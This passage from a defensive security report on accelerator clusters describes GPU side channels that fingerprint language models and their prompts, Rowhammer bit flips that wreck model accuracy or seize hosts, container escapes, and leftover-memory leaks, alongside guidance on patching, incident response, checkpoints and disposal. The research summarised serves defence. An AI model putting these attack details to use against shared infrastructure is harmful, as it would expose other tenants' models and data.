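*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another shared part in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and an accelerator in one module. All partitions share the counters that determine when data moves into accelerator memory. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use these counters to exchange about 8,500 bits per second. A program could also use them to identify a language model running in another partition with roughly 90% accuracy, and to estimate the length of its prompts to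 within about five tokens on average. The attacker needed only an ordinary account with its own partition.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared connection. At 8,500 bits per second, copying a 2 TB model would take about 60 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. They tested only the GH200, so the result may not apply to the B300s in the example cluster.

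Agencies that do not trust one another should each get whole servers, because users with separate accelerators in the same server still share the host, the BMC and the NVLink switches. This wastes capacity when a user needs only one accelerator. MIG is a reasonable compromise for users within one agency, while MPS and time-slicing are best kept for a single team's programs.

### Flipping bits in shared memory

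In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The attack caused eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They then tried four of those flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the most significant bit of a weight's exponent and cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit less significant bits and had almost no effect on accuracy.

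The same University of Toronto group has since extended this work in two papers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to take control of the tables that determine which memory a program can reach. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) obtained far more flips and defeated error correction. In all three studies, the attacker needed only to run a program on the card.

| Study | Error correction | Cards with flips | Result |
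|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | RTX A6000 | Eight flips; accuracy close to zero |
| GPUBreach | Off | RTX A6000 | Access to other programs' memory; accuracy as low as 0%; control of the host |
| GPUThor | Off | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per GB |
| GPUThor | On | RTX A6000 | About one crash an hour; control of the host |

(The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with error correction on for all four cards. The researchers could switch it on only for the A6000.)

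Error-correcting code (ECC) memory on these cards stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single correctable error. In that case, the card changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 detected errors and one silent error. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds even after a detected error, long enough for an attacker to use the corrupted data.

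On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning work by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, and some cloud providers leave it off by default. It is still worth having, because the GPUThor team needed about four days to find exploitable errors with ECC on. Staff could notice a rising error count in that time, although Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections.

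According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for US research, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring errors and reviewing who shares each card. NVIDIA says the IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the host. But GPUThor used a silent error to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on, so operators should not rely on these settings to separate hostile tenants. The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code, so operators should assume attackers have it.

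The example cluster's accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of the three studies flipped bits in HBM. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips turn it on automatically. However, the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped in HBM2, an older type, after about 20,000 activations of one row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in all four HBM2 chips tested, but only after at least a second without the refresh that normally preserves the data.

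Lin and colleagues note that MIG assigns users different memory channels and that confidential computing gives one virtual machine the whole accelerator. Either arrangement keeps an attacker's memory rows away from other tenants' data.

### Escapes from containers

Containers share the host's operating system kernel, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects them to the accelerators, has high privileges on the host. In 2024 Wiz found a critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container image take over the host. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed in February 2025. Wiz disclosed another critical flaw, CVE-2025-23266, the same year.

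In each case, the attacker only had to get the operator to run a malicious image. Toolkit versions 1.17.8 and later include all the fixes, and an assessor should ask which version each of the 1,024 hosts runs. MIG does not limit the damage, because an intruder who controls the host can reach all eight accelerators. Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine adds another barrier.

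### Between one user and the next

A program can also read data that an earlier program left in a GPU's memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrated this on Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs, using a small, fast area of memory. One AMD card leaked 181 MB for each question to a language model, and the researchers could reconstruct the model's answer. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, and the remedy was to install the makers' updates.

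Clearing the accelerator is not enough, because text from prompts can also remain in the host's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put sixteen pieces of marked text into prompts for a model running partly on a GPU and later recovered all of them from the host's memory.

SC-4, a control in both federal baselines, requires agencies to stop information passing between users through shared resources. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the public draft of SP 800-234, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) add that operators should clear user data from an accelerator before reassigning it. They leave the method to the operator and suggest that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay.

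When server 417 changes hands, the operator could use this procedure:

1. Stop the old user's programs and confirm that none are still running.
2. Overwrite accelerator and host memory, and erase the cache drives by replacing their encryption keys.
3. Reset the accelerators and NVLink switches, and restart the host. This clears caches and registers that overwriting may miss.
4. Compare the firmware and settings of every component with their reference values.
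5. Replace every storage key, certificate and password that the old job could have read.
6. Attest the server again, with fresh random numbers.
7. Return it to the scheduler only if every check passes.

Software can do all of this. If it took 15 minutes and 100 servers changed hands each day, the cluster would lose 200 accelerator-hours a day, or 0.1% of its capacity. The procedure does not work for a single MIG partition, because resetting the accelerator would stop other users' jobs on it.

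An assessor can test whether an accelerator's memory is cleared between users by filling it with a known pattern as one user, running the clearing procedure, and searching for the pattern as the next user. Repeating the test without clearing the memory checks that the search tool can find the pattern.

### Updating during a long training run

Updates arrive too often for an operator to stop work for each one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) covers flaws in NVIDIA's inference server and switch operating systems as of 18 August 2026. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) followed a week later and covers several products, including the software that manages NVIDIA's network fabric.

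Suppose the operator updates the example cluster in batches of 32 servers. Each batch needs 15 minutes to move jobs away, 69 to update the host side, 11 to update the accelerators, and 25 to restart, test and attest. The two update times are NVIDIA's figures for the DGX B200. Each batch takes two hours, so all 32 take 64 hours, with 3.1% of the accelerators out of service at any time during the update.

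| Federal deadline | Time allowed | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC flaw, 2025 | 21 days | Eight days, working eight hours a day |
| Three-day remediation under BOD 26-04 | 72 hours | 64 hours, working around the clock |
| GPUStack flaw, 2026 | About 48 hours | Too slow; batches of 48 would take 44 hours |

(GPUStack is ordinary software, so its own update would be quicker. The last row shows what a firmware flaw with the same deadline would require.)

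A rolling update suits a cluster with many small jobs. A training job that cannot run on fewer than all 1,024 servers would have to stop for the full 64 hours, losing 524,288 accelerator-hours. Updating every server at once would stop the job for two hours and lose 16,384 accelerator-hours, plus any work since the last checkpoint. Updating them all at once could also disable the whole cluster if the update is faulty, so a trial batch has to come first.

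A two-hour stop is only about 0.1% of a ten-week run, which weakens the argument for waiting. An operator who cannot stop and resume a job safely will also have trouble with ordinary hardware failures. Waiting for the next planned stop is reasonable if nobody is exploiting the flaw and few people can reach the affected part. That might be true of a flaw in a BMC on an isolated network, but not of one in the Container Toolkit, which every tenant's containers use.

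Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long jobs may outlast an agency's patch window and need "special handling". That guidance does not override a CISA directive. An assessor should ask for the date of each fix, the date it was installed, and the name of whoever approved any delay.

### When a server may be compromised

If an accelerator fails two attestation checks in a row, staff should first look for a known false alarm. NVIDIA warns that certain older drivers can make a healthy Hopper accelerator fail attestation after it repairs its own memory. A newer driver fixes this, but staff should treat the failures as a false alarm only if the accelerator passes after they install it.

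If no such explanation fits, staff should isolate server 417 without switching it off. The scheduler stops sending it work, the switches block its ports, and the key service revokes its certificates. One investigation machine keeps access to the BMC. Automatic repair must stay off until staff have saved the evidence.

Staff then collect evidence, starting with what would disappear first. They request a fresh attestation report and copy the accelerator memory, host memory and logs, followed by the firmware. Copying the 4.3 TB of accelerator and host memory takes about an hour over a 10-gigabit link. These copies may contain the model weights, so they need the same protection as the model. Investigators can't copy accelerator memory in confidential computing mode, so they have to rely on attestation reports and logs.

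Civilian agencies must also report incidents to CISA, normally within an hour of identifying them, and report major incidents to Congress within seven days.

To recover the server, staff should reinstall all its firmware from copies they have checked on another machine. They should start with the BMC, using the board's protected recovery copy or a direct connection to the chip, because a compromised BMC could alter the images it installs on other parts. The server then goes through the full procedure for a change of user.

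Some parts are not worth saving. Staff should scrap a part if:

- someone has extracted its identity key, because the secret in the fuses cannot change
- altered firmware returns after a clean installation
- an inspection finds added or modified components
- the intruder could have changed its firmware, and staff have no reliable way to read or replace it

### Which checkpoints to distrust

Because training combines the results of every server, one compromised server can affect every part of a checkpoint, including the parts that other servers saved.

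Any checkpoint saved after the earliest time the intruder could have had access is suspect, even if it was saved before the alarm. For example, if the alarm comes at 15:00 on Thursday and investigators trace the first unexplained login to 02:00 on Tuesday, a job that saves a checkpoint every four hours will have about 15 suspect checkpoints. Going back to the last checkpoint before the login loses at least 61 hours of training, or about 500,000 accelerator-hours. A clean attestation report from Wednesday does not show that Wednesday's checkpoints are safe, because the report does not cover the weights.

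Storing a hash of each checkpoint on a separate system lets staff detect changes made after the job saved the file, but not false results the job wrote into it. Staff should open suspect checkpoints only on an isolated machine, since some common formats can run code when a program loads them.

An operator that keeps only the last three checkpoints would have no safe checkpoint to restore in this example. It should also keep daily and weekly copies where the training job cannot delete them.

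### Return and disposal

MP-6, which is in both baselines, requires agencies to sanitise storage media before disposal, release or reuse. The draft of SP 800-234 adds nothing to it for accelerators. NIST's SP 800-88, currently in Revision 2 (September 2025), describes three methods. Staff clear a device by overwriting or resetting it with ordinary commands, which protects the data against simple recovery tools. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory. Destruction does the same and also leaves the device unusable. Deleting the key to encrypted data can count as purging if the encryption is sound and no copy of the key remains. The NSA's own destruction rules apply to national security systems.

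| Part | What it may hold | Working part | Failed part | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Weights, checkpoints, users' files | Delete the encryption key, then check the result | Destroy | A record for each serial number |
| Accelerator memory | Weights and prompts, while it has power | Overwrite, then disconnect the power | Disconnect the power | The maker's list of memory that keeps data without power |
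| Firmware stores | Passwords, certificates, network addresses, logs | Delete the settings and reinstall the maker's firmware | Destroy the chip or board | A reading of the store afterwards |
| Fused keys | The device's permanent identity | Remove the device from the inventory and the verifier | The same; destroy the chip if policy requires it | An attestation attempt that the verifier refuses |

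The fused key still works after the agency sells the accelerator, although it contains none of the agency's data. If the inventory still listed accelerator 3, its next owner could use the key to pass the accelerator off as part of the cluster.

Failed devices are the hardest to sanitise. A drive's controller carries out the erase command, so if the controller fails, the drive cannot erase itself, and its memory chips still hold the data. A repairer could attach a working controller and read the data. Self-encryption helps only if the operator set a password to unlock the drive's key while the drive still worked. Having the job encrypt its own files with a key stored off the drive is better, because deleting that key makes the files unreadable even on a dead drive.

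If 1% of the example cluster's 10,240 drives failed each year, about 102 would need replacing, and each could hold a complete 2 TB model. Many warranties require the customer to return the failed part. The purchase contract should let the agency keep or destroy failed drives and boards that store data and still receive replacements.

Before returning an accelerator with many memory errors, staff should check which jobs were running when the errors occurred and save the logs, because an attack could have caused errors that look like wear. On the A6000, the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank makes the card eligible for replacement, and the GPUThor attack caused that many within 18 hours.
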